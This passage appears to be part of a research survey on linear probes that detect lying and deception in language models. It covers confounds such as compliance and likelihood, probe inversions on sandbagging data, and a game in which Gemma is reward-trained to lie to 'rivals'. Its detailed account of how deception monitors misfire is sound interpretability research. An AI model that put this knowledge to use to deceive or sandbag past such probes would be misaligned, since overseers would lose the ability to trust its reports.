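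Their clusters of correlated probes don't separate lying from misleading either. The "trick" instruction is to create a false impression without lying, and its probe falls in a tight cluster with those for forgery, exaggeration and white lies. The probes for concealment and partial truth fall in a looser cluster with those for overt lies. This is some evidence for a direction common to lying and misleading, although a general response to improper instructions could also explain it.

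Each type of deception has only one instruction pair, so the effect of the type can't be separated from the effect of the wording. Researchers could write ten pairs for each type and check whether type matters more than wording. They could also test the evasion probe on someone who answers indirectly to hide a birthday surprise from an eavesdropper, when the listener fully understands the answer. A specialised probe may be useful to a developer even if it relies on a confound, provided that the confound accompanies the deception in deployment. But its success would not show that the model represents different kinds of deception separately.

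A broader training set can also compete with a narrow one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families and compared them with the Did-You-Lie probe, which was trained on lies about the locations of cities. On seven models with hidden goals, the broadly trained probes scored higher by a median of 0.19. But they also had a different architecture, which accounted for 0.09 to 0.21 of the gap, depending on the layer. The result therefore shows that one broad probe can work well, but it is weak evidence of how much the breadth of the training data helped.

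### Inversions between kinds of deception

The most striking disagreements between directions are inversions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes. One dataset contains answers to factual questions after an honest or a dishonest prompt, a second contains role-play, and a third, based on MASK, contains answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. Each probe worked almost perfectly on its own dataset, but performance on the other datasets varied greatly.

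| Training data and test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted answers, tested on MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play, tested on MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Role-play, tested on prompted answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| MASK, tested on role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The first row goes from a strong inversion at 4B to fairly good transfer at 12B, then to an even stronger inversion at 27B. This fits poorly with Kumar's conclusion that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow. If two concepts have a stable relation, transfer between them should not reverse twice among models of one family. Accidental features of the datasets, which each model represents somewhat differently, would explain the reversals more easily.

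Kumar tried to rule out one such accident, the choice of layer, by retraining probes at the layer that suited the test data. On average this didn't help. However, the paper reports a mean transfer AUROC of 0.602 for the 27B model before retraining, while its own transfer results for that model average about 0.42, so this check is hard to rely on.

Another of Kumar's experiments suggests that the layer can matter a lot. When he asked the 27B model to answer in styles such as a child's or Shakespeare's, a probe from layer 27 fell to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.485. Adding four other styles to the training data raised the average to 0.983 on four unseen styles, and he attributes the original failure to narrow training data. But the new probe came from layer 34, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921, so most of the improvement came with the change of layer.

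Another problem is that between 29% and 41% of the prompted answers labelled deceptive, depending on the model, contained the correct answer despite the instruction to give a false one. Kumar found that in the 4B and 27B models, the probe detected these failed lies just as well as the successful ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. So this direction responds to dishonesty without requiring a false statement, as Berger would want, but it may only be detecting the dishonest prompt, which is present in both cases. Kumar thinks the equal scores favour that explanation, though he doesn't rule out that the probe detects an intention to deceive.

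Kumar could not test sandbagging because at most one usable example was left for each model. An independent researcher tested it in 2026 with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets. They ran the original 70B model's responses through five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a separate probe on each dataset. The five probes trained on role-play had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they tended to rank deliberate underperformance as more honest than genuine effort. The average AUROC across all 30 tests between different datasets was 0.468.

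The role-play examples are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging examples are answers to multiple-choice questions. In a follow-up on Llama 3.2 3B, the same researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence containing only the selected answer. The effect depended on which response tokens were averaged.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original responses | AUROC on fixed sentences |
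|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Averaging only the last four tokens removed the inversion for the original responses. With the fixed sentences, both averaging rules gave AUROCs below 0.5, so a uniform format did not produce agreement. Removing the formatting tags alone had not helped in earlier trials either. Each averaging rule had its own probe, trained on role-play activations averaged the same way, so the two rows differ in probe direction as well as in the tokens averaged.

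The topic of the questions may also matter. The sandbagging questions come from several exams, and in the follow-up, the exam alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. One of these exams tests hazardous knowledge, and most of its responses are labelled deceptive. A role-play probe that gave such questions low scores would invert even if it contained no information about deception. The follow-up did not establish whether the probes use this cue, but the opposite effects of the fixed sentence also appeared within each exam.

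### Two concepts or two formats

None of these failures shows that a model has separate concepts for lying and for other deception. Berger's probes respond differently to lies and misleading truths, but he trained them only to separate true from false statements. The role-play inversion is more striking but less informative, because the two datasets differ in kind of deception, format, topic and length, and a different token rule can remove the inversion. Format alone doesn't explain it, since the ranking stayed inverted for the fixed sentences. At present, the results support neither separate concepts nor format alone as the explanation, and a low AUROC here shows only that two estimates disagree on a particular set of texts.

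Berger's questions could support a better experiment, because each comes with a lie, a misleading truth and an honest answer. Researchers could train one direction to separate the lies from the honest answers and another to separate the misleading truths from the honest answers, then test each on the other contrast with new questions. The model, layer, tokens and format would stay the same. Both honest classes would need to include honest but irrelevant answers, so that neither direction could succeed just by detecting whether an answer fits its question.

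If each direction worked on its own contrast but failed on the other, separate representations of lying and misleading would be a credible explanation. If both transferred, a shared direction would be more plausible. Ninety-seven questions are probably too few, so the researchers should first measure each direction's split-half agreement.

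## Agreement caused by likelihood, compliance or another confound

Two honesty directions can also agree because the same confound accompanies honesty in both datasets. Both directions will then contain the confound, even if different people wrote the datasets about different topics. This can only be detected with data in which honesty occurs without the confound, or the confound without honesty.

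### A truth vector and a confound vector

Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true example and −1 for a false one. Let $c$ be 1 for an example that has the confound, such as a reply that follows its instructions, and −1 for one that does not. In the simplest model, an activation is the sum

$$x = x_0 + \tau v + c\,u,$$

where $v$ is the truth vector, $u$ is the confound vector, and $x_0$ is everything else, which has the same average $\bar x_0$ in both classes.

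Suppose half of the examples are true and half have the confound. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $\tau$ and $c$, then $c$ averages $\rho$ among the true examples and $-\rho$ among the false ones. The class averages are therefore $\bar x_0 + v + \rho u$ and $\bar x_0 - v - \rho u$, and the difference of means is

$$\theta = 2(v + \rho u).$$

Apart from the factor of 2, which doesn't affect angles, the direction is the truth vector plus a multiple of the confound vector, where the multiple is the correlation between truth and the confound in the dataset. A larger sample with the same design gives a more precise estimate of this sum but does not remove the confound.

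Suppose the truth vector is $v$ = (1, 0) and the confound vector is $u$ = (0, 2). In two datasets about different topics, every true example has the confound and no false example does. Both datasets give the direction (1, 2), so their cosine is 1. A clean dataset, in which truth and the confound are uncorrelated, gives (1, 0), whose cosine with the other two is only about 0.45. A researcher who compared all three directions and trusted the majority would discard the clean one.

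In test data where the confound opposes truth, true examples are at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2). The direction (1, 2) gives the true examples a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and the false ones a score of 3, so both confounded directions score every false example above every true one.

| Correlation of truth and confound in the training data | Direction | Cosine with the clean direction | Score of true examples where the confound opposes truth |
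|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | −1 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.45 | −3 |

False examples have the opposite score, so a negative number in the last column means an inversion. With these numbers, any correlation above 0.25 causes an inversion, although the direction is still close to the truth vector at 0.25. An inversion therefore shows that a direction contains a confound, but not that it consists mostly of the confound.

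The earlier model of negation has the same form. Its confound is the association between a city and a country, whose correlation with truth is 1 in affirmative statements and −1 in negated ones.

A better estimator can help when the correlation is only partial. If noise with a variance of 1 is added along each axis in the row with a correlation of 0.5, the variance within each class is 1 for truth and 4 for the confound, because the confound's own variation adds 3. The linear discriminant divides the difference in means along each axis by the variance along that axis, so it gives the confound a quarter of the weight it gives truth. True examples in the opposed data then score 0.5 instead of −1, and the inversion disappears. But if the correlation is 1, the confound doesn't vary within a class apart from the noise, and the discriminant has the same direction as the difference of means.

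Logistic regression also corrects for partial confounding, but less reliably. When it can separate the training classes perfectly, it approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that if a concept occupies a single dimension, the examples closest to this boundary determine whether the probe also uses a correlated feature. Adding counterexamples to a dataset may therefore help little unless some of them are among those closest examples.

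### Correct answers that the model rejects

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applies a similar model to real activations, using two properties that usually go together: whether an answer is correct, and whether the language model judges it correct. Four language models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each mathematics or film question eight times. Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer per question, asked the language model whether it believed each was correct, and discarded pairs in which either judgement was uncertain. The activations come from the end of the answer, before the language model was asked to judge it.

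Let $a$ be the vector for correctness and $b$ the vector for self-judgement. The contrast between correct answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects has the direction $2(a+b)$. The conflict cases are wrong answers that the model endorses and correct answers that it rejects. Along this direction, their average scores differ by

$$2(a+b)^{\top}\,2(b-a) = 4\left(\lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2\right).$$

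The endorsed wrong answers score higher on average exactly when the self-judgement vector is longer, whatever the angle between the two vectors.

Lu computed directions from correctness labels alone, training on mathematics and testing on films, or the reverse. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. When Lu estimated the self-judgement and correctness parts of the direction separately, the self-judgement part transferred between subjects in every model, but the correctness part did not.

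Self-judgement is a confound when predicting errors but closer to the target when detecting lies, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. Lu's result is some of the best evidence that directions built from correct and incorrect answers may track belief more than fact. However, the models gave both right and wrong answers to every question in this test, so they had no stable default belief about the answer. Their judgements may reflect how convincing a particular answer looked.

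### The ally and the rival

The worst case is a correlation of 1, where two candidate labels agree on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a game. A prompt tells the model a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial so that no letter always means 1.

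| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains one probe for truth and another for the prescribed answer, using only ally trials, where the model is expected to be honest. Both probes are trained on the same activations and labels, so they are identical. No statistical method can determine from ally trials which property the probe tracks, even with more trials or a test on new ones. On rival trials, though, a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer would give opposite rankings.

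For the same reason, the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must sum to 1, whatever the model. The prescribed answer on these trials is always the opposite of the bit, so switching labels swaps the classes and reverses every pair that AUROC compares. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for the truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, the ally-trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth over three training runs, while a probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. Because of the ambiguity, someone who saw only the ally-trained probe's score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

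The second probe had the advantage of about twice as many training examples and correct labels for rival trials. Its success shows that the secret bit is still linearly recoverable. A linear probe could not compute the bit from the user's role and the prescribed answer alone, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the two features can reproduce that pattern. The result does not establish that the model has a single truth direction, since joint training can find one direction that fits very different datasets.

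The probe might simply detect a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma, the jointly trained probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it detected a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests the model computes the inferred bit. But no model in this version combined consistent deception with an ally-trained AUROC near zero. There is also no good evidence that Gemma used the direction in the original game, since adding it to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

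Perfect aliasing allows an inversion but does not guarantee one. In earlier layers of the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials correctly. In one training run, its AUROC fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The same labels can therefore produce a direction that tracks the truth in one layer or model and the prescribed answer in another.

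The angle between the directions is a weak indicator of whether their rankings will differ. In four reward-trained models, the ally-trained and jointly trained directions had last-layer cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, far above chance for unrelated directions. In the invented example, directions with a cosine of 0.45 could still produce opposite rankings.

### Two probes that pass the same check

Jayabahu also compared 15 wordings of a prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials with a reference wording and kept it fixed, then trained a new probe on the ally trials for each of the other wordings.

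With one wording, the fixed probe and the new probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so a researcher who saw only honest replies would have found that the two probes agreed perfectly. On the same rival trials, though, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

Across the 14 wordings, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Differences in how often the model lied do not explain the larger range. Two wordings that produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials gave new probes with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. A researcher who trained a probe for each prompt and compared the results could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. A fixed probe avoids this mistake but may fail on new data. When Jayabahu trained a probe jointly on stated bits and applied it unchanged to inferred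 ones, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

### How closely an instruction matches a lie

Aliasing also affects instruction pairs, where the label records which instruction the model received. Suppose the model writes its own answers, and let $d_h$ be the rate at which it lies after the honest instruction and $d_d$ the rate after the dishonest one. With equally many examples of each, the labels "had the dishonest instruction" and "lied" agree at a rate of

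$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h) + d_d\right].$$

In Jayabahu's game, one Gemma model never lied to rivals after the honest instruction and always lied after the dishonest one, so the instruction predicted lying perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time after the honest instruction and 68.8% after the dishonest one, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on behaviour 78.5% of the time. It is harder to tell whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie when the model obeys more often. Only the replies in which the model disobeyed can show the difference, and researchers who discard them lose that evidence.

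Jayabahu inserted responses that said nothing about the bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished which instruction came before the response, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when tested on new trials and new wordings. A probe can therefore score highly on held-out instruction pairs even when there are no lies to detect.

Other groups have reported deception probes with AUROCs below 0.5, but Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused those failures. The game differs greatly from ordinary deception because its answers are one word long and the prompt usually states the truth. Still, it shows that an AUROC near zero is not by itself evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth.

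### True text and likely text

Likelihood is an obvious possible confound, because models learn to predict text and much of that text is true. Marks and Tegmark tested for it with a dataset of text that makes no factual claims. LLaMA-13B wrote short passages whose final token was either the most likely one or the 100th most likely. A probe trained to separate these endings should track likelihood rather than truth.

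They also measured how strongly truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns a high probability to the associated word after "not". The likelihood probe was accurate on data such as the Spanish translations and worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated.

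If truth directions were only likelihood directions, they would fail in the same way. In the larger models, probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements did not fail this way, so they must capture more than likelihood. This argument doesn't cover probes trained only on affirmative statements. At correlations of 0.85 and 0.95, truth and likelihood are almost completely confounded, so directions from two such datasets could agree mainly because of likelihood.

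Adding the likelihood direction changed the model's verdicts on Spanish translations by a surprising amount. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. A test on negated translations would have been more informative.

### Six probes that agree on persona replies

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for confounds in probes that other groups had built to detect lies. They began with 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each prompt could describe the character but not tell the model how to answer. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and refined the questions, a model judged the answers, and the first author checked them by hand. Three models answered each of the final 1,486 questions twice, correctly as a helpful assistant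 and falsely in character, for a total of 8,916 replies.

The probes differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on DolusChat, a set of 129,776 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the prompt. The table gives their AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the characters. In the first column of results, each reply follows the prompt that produced it, while in the other two, the true and false replies follow the same prompt.

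| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Persona prompt for both | Assistant prompt for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in the assistant's turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Instruction pairs (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
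| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |

Looking only at these six probes selects for agreement. With the original prompts, they seem to agree well, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.94, but three other probes had AUROCs between 0.196 and 0.628.

Probes can also have similar AUROCs without having similar directions. If two probes each have an AUROC of 0.90, with normally distributed scores and independent errors, their scores correlate at only about 0.45. Von Klinski and colleagues do not report cosines or correlations between the probes.

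A probe could also use at least two shortcuts to classify the replies. The prompt alone reveals the label, so a probe with no information about truth could score 1.0 by recognizing the prompt. Likelihood is a weaker shortcut, because the true reply was the more likely of the two in 83.1% of pairs. Instruction-following can't explain the agreement here, because every reply fits its own prompt.

Giving both replies the same persona prompt removes the first shortcut. It also reverses the second, because the true reply is now out of character, which makes it less likely and less compliant than the false one. The six AUROCs spread out, ranging from 0.328 to 0.901, and two are inversions.

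The drop may occur because the model would not have written the true reply in character. The last column tests this explanation, because there the false reply is the one that doesn't fit the prompt. Five of the six probes do better with the assistant prompt than with the persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rises from 0.328 to 0.991. So most of the probes respond both to whether a reply is true and to whether it fits its prompt. The probe built from Zou and colleagues' instruction pairs does worse with the assistant prompt, so some other property of the prompts must affect it.

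### Setting truth against three confounds

To find out which confounds matter, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which a candidate confound always opposes truth.

In the likelihood test, the prompt contains a long series of questions under a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. Nearly all the earlier answers are wrong, so the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every example. However, the prompt also states the correct answer to each question, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply repeats it.

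In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character with a private false belief. For example, Nora thinks that 7 times 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither answer breaks an instruction. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs would rank 13 above 42.

In the compliance test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" with a number in square brackets. The true reply is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so bracket shape does not predict the label.

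| Training data of the probe | Likelihood opposes truth | Persona belief opposes truth | Compliance opposes truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in the assistant's turn | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs (Zou and colleagues) | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenes | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
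| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

Likelihood affects some of the probes but inverts only one. The probe trained on true and false statements passes the likelihood test, probably because half of its training statements contain "not", and false statements with "not" tend to be more likely than true ones.

None of the six inverts on persona belief, which fits the earlier evidence that truth probes do not simply track the character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also used truth probes on models in character. They accept that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, but they found that their truth probe was nearly orthogonal to a probe separating what a historical era believed from what it considered false. This is weak evidence by itself, because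 two truth directions can be nearly orthogonal and still transfer to each other.

On the compliance test, all six probes invert, with AUROCs for truth from 0.03 to 0.39. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this test, so by Jayabahu's identity the probes detect compliance with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.97. Difficulty with arithmetic would only have brought the AUROCs close to 0.5, and all six probes scored above 0.5 on the persona-belief test, which also includes arithmetic.

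A plausible reason is that compliance matches the honesty label on every example in the three training datasets. In the lists of true and false statements, a true statement can be read as complying with a user's request for a fact, and a false one as failing to comply. In the two sets of instruction pairs, a true statement appears after both a request for honesty, which it complies with, and a request for an untruthful answer, which it violates. The two sets of instruction pairs are nearly identical and contain no false statements, so they look very different from the lists, but a probe trained on any of the three datasets could learn compliance.

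How much of each direction consists of compliance is still unknown. In the invented example, a direction inverted completely despite having a cosine of 0.71 with the truth vector. The test also uses a blatant breach of format, and a confound that is strong in the test data can reverse the ranking even if the direction contains little of it. A graded test would be more informative, for instance one that compares a wrong kind of bracket with a missing full stop.

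The shared inversion also depends on the model. On Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, only four of the six probes invert on compliance, and they are not the same four on both models. The DolusChat probe scores 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4, while the "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.625 and 0.990. The datasets make confounding possible, but whether a probe picks up the confound depends on how the model represents the texts.

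### A probe trained against the confounds

Von Klinski and colleagues then tried to repair the probe trained on true and false statements. They kept its affirmative and negated statements and added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the prompt says always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled "honest" because it is correct, although it breaks the instruction. The models assigned over 99% of the two options' combined probability to the wrong answer that followed the instruction, so the correct answer in these examples is both unlikely and noncompliant.

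The three formats have equal weight. If a true statement counts as compliant when the user asks for a fact, truth and compliance agree in two thirds of the examples and disagree in one third. The repair therefore ends the perfect aliasing but leaves a correlation of 1/3, which would still invert the difference of means in the invented example. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can use the counterexamples to give the confound less weight.

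On Llama, the repaired probe has an AUROC of 1.000 on all three confound tests. As its authors say, this is not very surprising, because they trained it on examples that set truth against likelihood and compliance, and two of the tests do the same. The third test uses characters with private beliefs, which the training data don't include, but three of the six earlier probes also scored at least 0.993 on it, so it isn't very demanding.

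The persona replies are an independent test because they are free-form sentences on topics such as astrology and the Moon landing, while the training data cover cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. When both replies follow the persona prompt, the repaired probe has an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the probe it is based on. It still reaches 0.975 when trained without the chemical symbols, so the improvement comes from the new type of question rather than the extra topic.

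Its AUROC with the assistant prompt is 0.978, hardly different from its AUROC with the other prompt. The replies and their labels are the same in both cases, but the true reply fits the assistant prompt, while the false reply fits the other one. A probe that had only learned to give disobedient replies higher scores would have done much worse with the assistant prompt.

Even this test is not completely independent, because the same researchers designed the repair after seeing how earlier probes failed on the persona replies. The shared persona prompt also sets truth against the two confounds they had trained against, so success there is little evidence that the probe resists other confounds. The weakest results came from fictional characters. On Gemma 3, the repaired probe's AUROC was 0.900 overall but only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The DolusChat probe did slightly better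 overall, at 0.934.

The "Did you lie?" probe shows that a direction can pass all three confound tests and still fail. On Gemma 4, the probe's AUROCs on these tests were 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, but its AUROC fell to 0.171 with a shared persona prompt. When asked whether it lied, a model that stays in character as a flat-earther might treat the statement that the Earth is round as the lie. If so, the test with Nora missed the problem because she only holds a false belief, while the flat-earther also expresses it.

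## Whether the datasets and their authors are independent

Six of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama 3.3 70B were trained on data designed by five research groups, yet all six ranked true replies below false ones when the compliant reply was false. These groups may not be independent sources, because they borrow facts and prompts from one another and often study the same model.

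### Where the datasets come from

Many of the datasets go back to the True-False dataset that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made it. For cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, Azaria and Mitchell filled templates with entries from reference sources. They made false versions by swapping in a random wrong entry, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. For a sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote both the true and the false sentences, and two people checked them.

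Zou and colleagues built the instruction pairs in *Representation Engineering* (2023) from the true scientific facts in this dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same facts and almost the same prompts, replacing the word "untruthful" with "dishonest". Later groups also trained probes on Zou and colleagues' pairs in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). Any agreement among these papers is therefore based on one collection of sentences written by ChatGPT and one idea for a prompt.

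| Dataset | Who wrote the facts or questions | Instruction or role in the prompt | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset | Reference sources and templates; ChatGPT for scientific facts | None | OPT 6.7B, Llama 2 7B |
| Zou and colleagues' instruction pairs | ChatGPT, through Azaria and Mitchell | Be honest, or be untruthful | Llama 3.3 70B, in later reproductions |
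| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction pairs | ChatGPT, through Azaria and Mitchell | Be honest, or be dishonest | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play scenes | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, after an earlier set by Pacchiardi and colleagues | A character with a reason to deceive or to be truthful | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Marks and Tegmark's lists | Their own cities, Spanish words and numbers; companies from Azaria and Mitchell | None | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B |
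| von Klinski and colleagues' repaired probe | Marks and Tegmark's cities and Spanish words; chemical symbols from Azaria and Mitchell | State a fact, or always answer wrongly | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| von Klinski and colleagues' persona replies | Claude Opus 4.8, starting from human examples | A character who denies facts, or a helpful assistant | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
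| Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth | Gemini 3 Pro for four kinds; an older dataset for ethics | No instruction to lie | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Ying and colleagues' inverted set | Azaria and Mitchell | Pretend to be a dishonest person | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction | Claude Opus | A question template from Liars' Bench | Llama 3.3 70B and three others |

The "Did you lie?" probe and the probe trained on true and false statements both use the locations of cities. Lennart Bürger, who proposed the two-dimensional truth subspace in 2024, also co-wrote von Klinski and colleagues' paper. Marks and Tegmark adapted one of their test sets from work by Meng and colleagues, and Pacchiardi and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from the same source for *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). For another part of their dataset, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote a few facts by hand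 and had GPT-3.5 write the rest.

Shared facts probably matter less than shared instructions. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiment, the instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, far more than the statements did. A common origin doesn't guarantee agreement either. With a shared persona prompt, Zou and colleagues' probe did much better than Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', although their training data differ in one word. The two groups computed their directions differently, so each direction has its own errors as well as those it inherits.

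Researchers also adjust probes to agree with existing data. Von Klinski and colleagues would have picked layer 4 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe under their usual rule, but they used layer 22, where the probe does best on Pacchiardi and colleagues' role-play data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had chosen the layer the same way. The probe's success on role-play is therefore partly a result of the choice. Another probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?". They chose its sign from their results, and it is the reverse of what the question suggests. If such a probe ranks lies correctly on similar data, that is not evidence that the question picks out deception. The probe had an AUROC of 0.196 on von Klinski and colleagues' original persona replies, so the chosen sign did not carry over.

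### How many datasets there really are

Suppose $n$ datasets each give an estimate with the same error variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of the estimates is then as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten datasets and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more datasets of the same kind never raises it above 2. The correlation for honesty datasets is unknown, and it surely differs from pair to pair, but the formula shows why a long list of agreeing papers may be worth little more than two.

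*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares how 56 benchmarks rank language models, corrects for a similar lack of independence. Models from one developer's family tend to have similar scores, so the paper computes its margins of error by resampling whole families. Researchers who compare honesty directions could likewise resample whole groups of datasets that share a source, treating all the datasets derived from Azaria and Mitchell's facts as one unit.

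Al Zami and colleagues built their knowledge direction from answerable and unanswerable questions written by Claude. To check it, they built a second direction from new, more closely matched questions, which Claude also wrote. A text classifier could tell the new answerable questions from the new unanswerable ones 86% of the time, down from 95% for the original questions. The second direction met all 11 criteria they had fixed beforehand, and its cosine with the first was 0.99. Because they scored both directions on the same replies, they say the agreement is not independent evidence.

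The 0.99 agreement shows that the direction doesn't depend on the particular questions in the first set. But both sets could share any habit Claude has when writing unanswerable questions, as well as effects of the question template and the scripted denial.

They learned more by changing the template than they could have by adding a hundred questions in the old one. When they rebuilt the direction without the benchmark's wording, it did as well as before on identically worded denials, with AUROCs of 0.794 on Llama and 0.837 on Mistral. On Mistral, however, its average transfer to other datasets fell from 0.799 to 0.614. The direction can therefore separate lies from honest denials without the template, but some of its transfer to other datasets depends on the template.

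Directions built from a single source can also agree closely. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) adds a prompt to the True-False statements and compares the directions for different topics. The direction for chemical elements has cosines of 0.78 to 0.83 with the other five. The highest is with scientific facts, the only topic whose statements ChatGPT wrote, so this comparison shows no sign that AI-written sentences produce a distinct direction. But all the topics share the added prompt, which may account for part of the similarity.

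### The same microscope with different specimens

Researchers comparing honesty directions usually use the same model and the same method of recording activations and fitting a linear direction, and change only the texts. Hacking's example instead used different microscopes to view the same platelets. Comparing honesty directions is more like examining differently prepared specimens under one electron microscope. Biologists once had this kind of evidence for the mesosome, which is now regarded as an artifact of specimen preparation.

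The two designs exclude nearly opposite errors. The platelet comparison was evidence against imaging artefacts, but it could not exclude damage from cutting or mounting the slices. Agreement between contrast datasets is evidence that the directions don't come from peculiarities of one set of texts, such as its topic, its template or one author's labelling rule. It can't exclude artefacts of features the datasets share or of a method applied to all of them. If dishonest replies are shorter in every dataset, and averaging over tokens makes activations depend on length, then every direction will partly reflect length, however different the topics are. Any two classes whose average activations differ will also yield a single linear direction, whether or not the model represents the distinction along one line.

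Changing the language model helps only partly. Directions from two models are in different spaces, so researchers can compare how well they perform but not measure the angle between them. Models also learn from overlapping text and have similar architectures, so they may share a fault. The failure on compliance did differ between Llama and the two Gemma models, so comparing models can still be informative.

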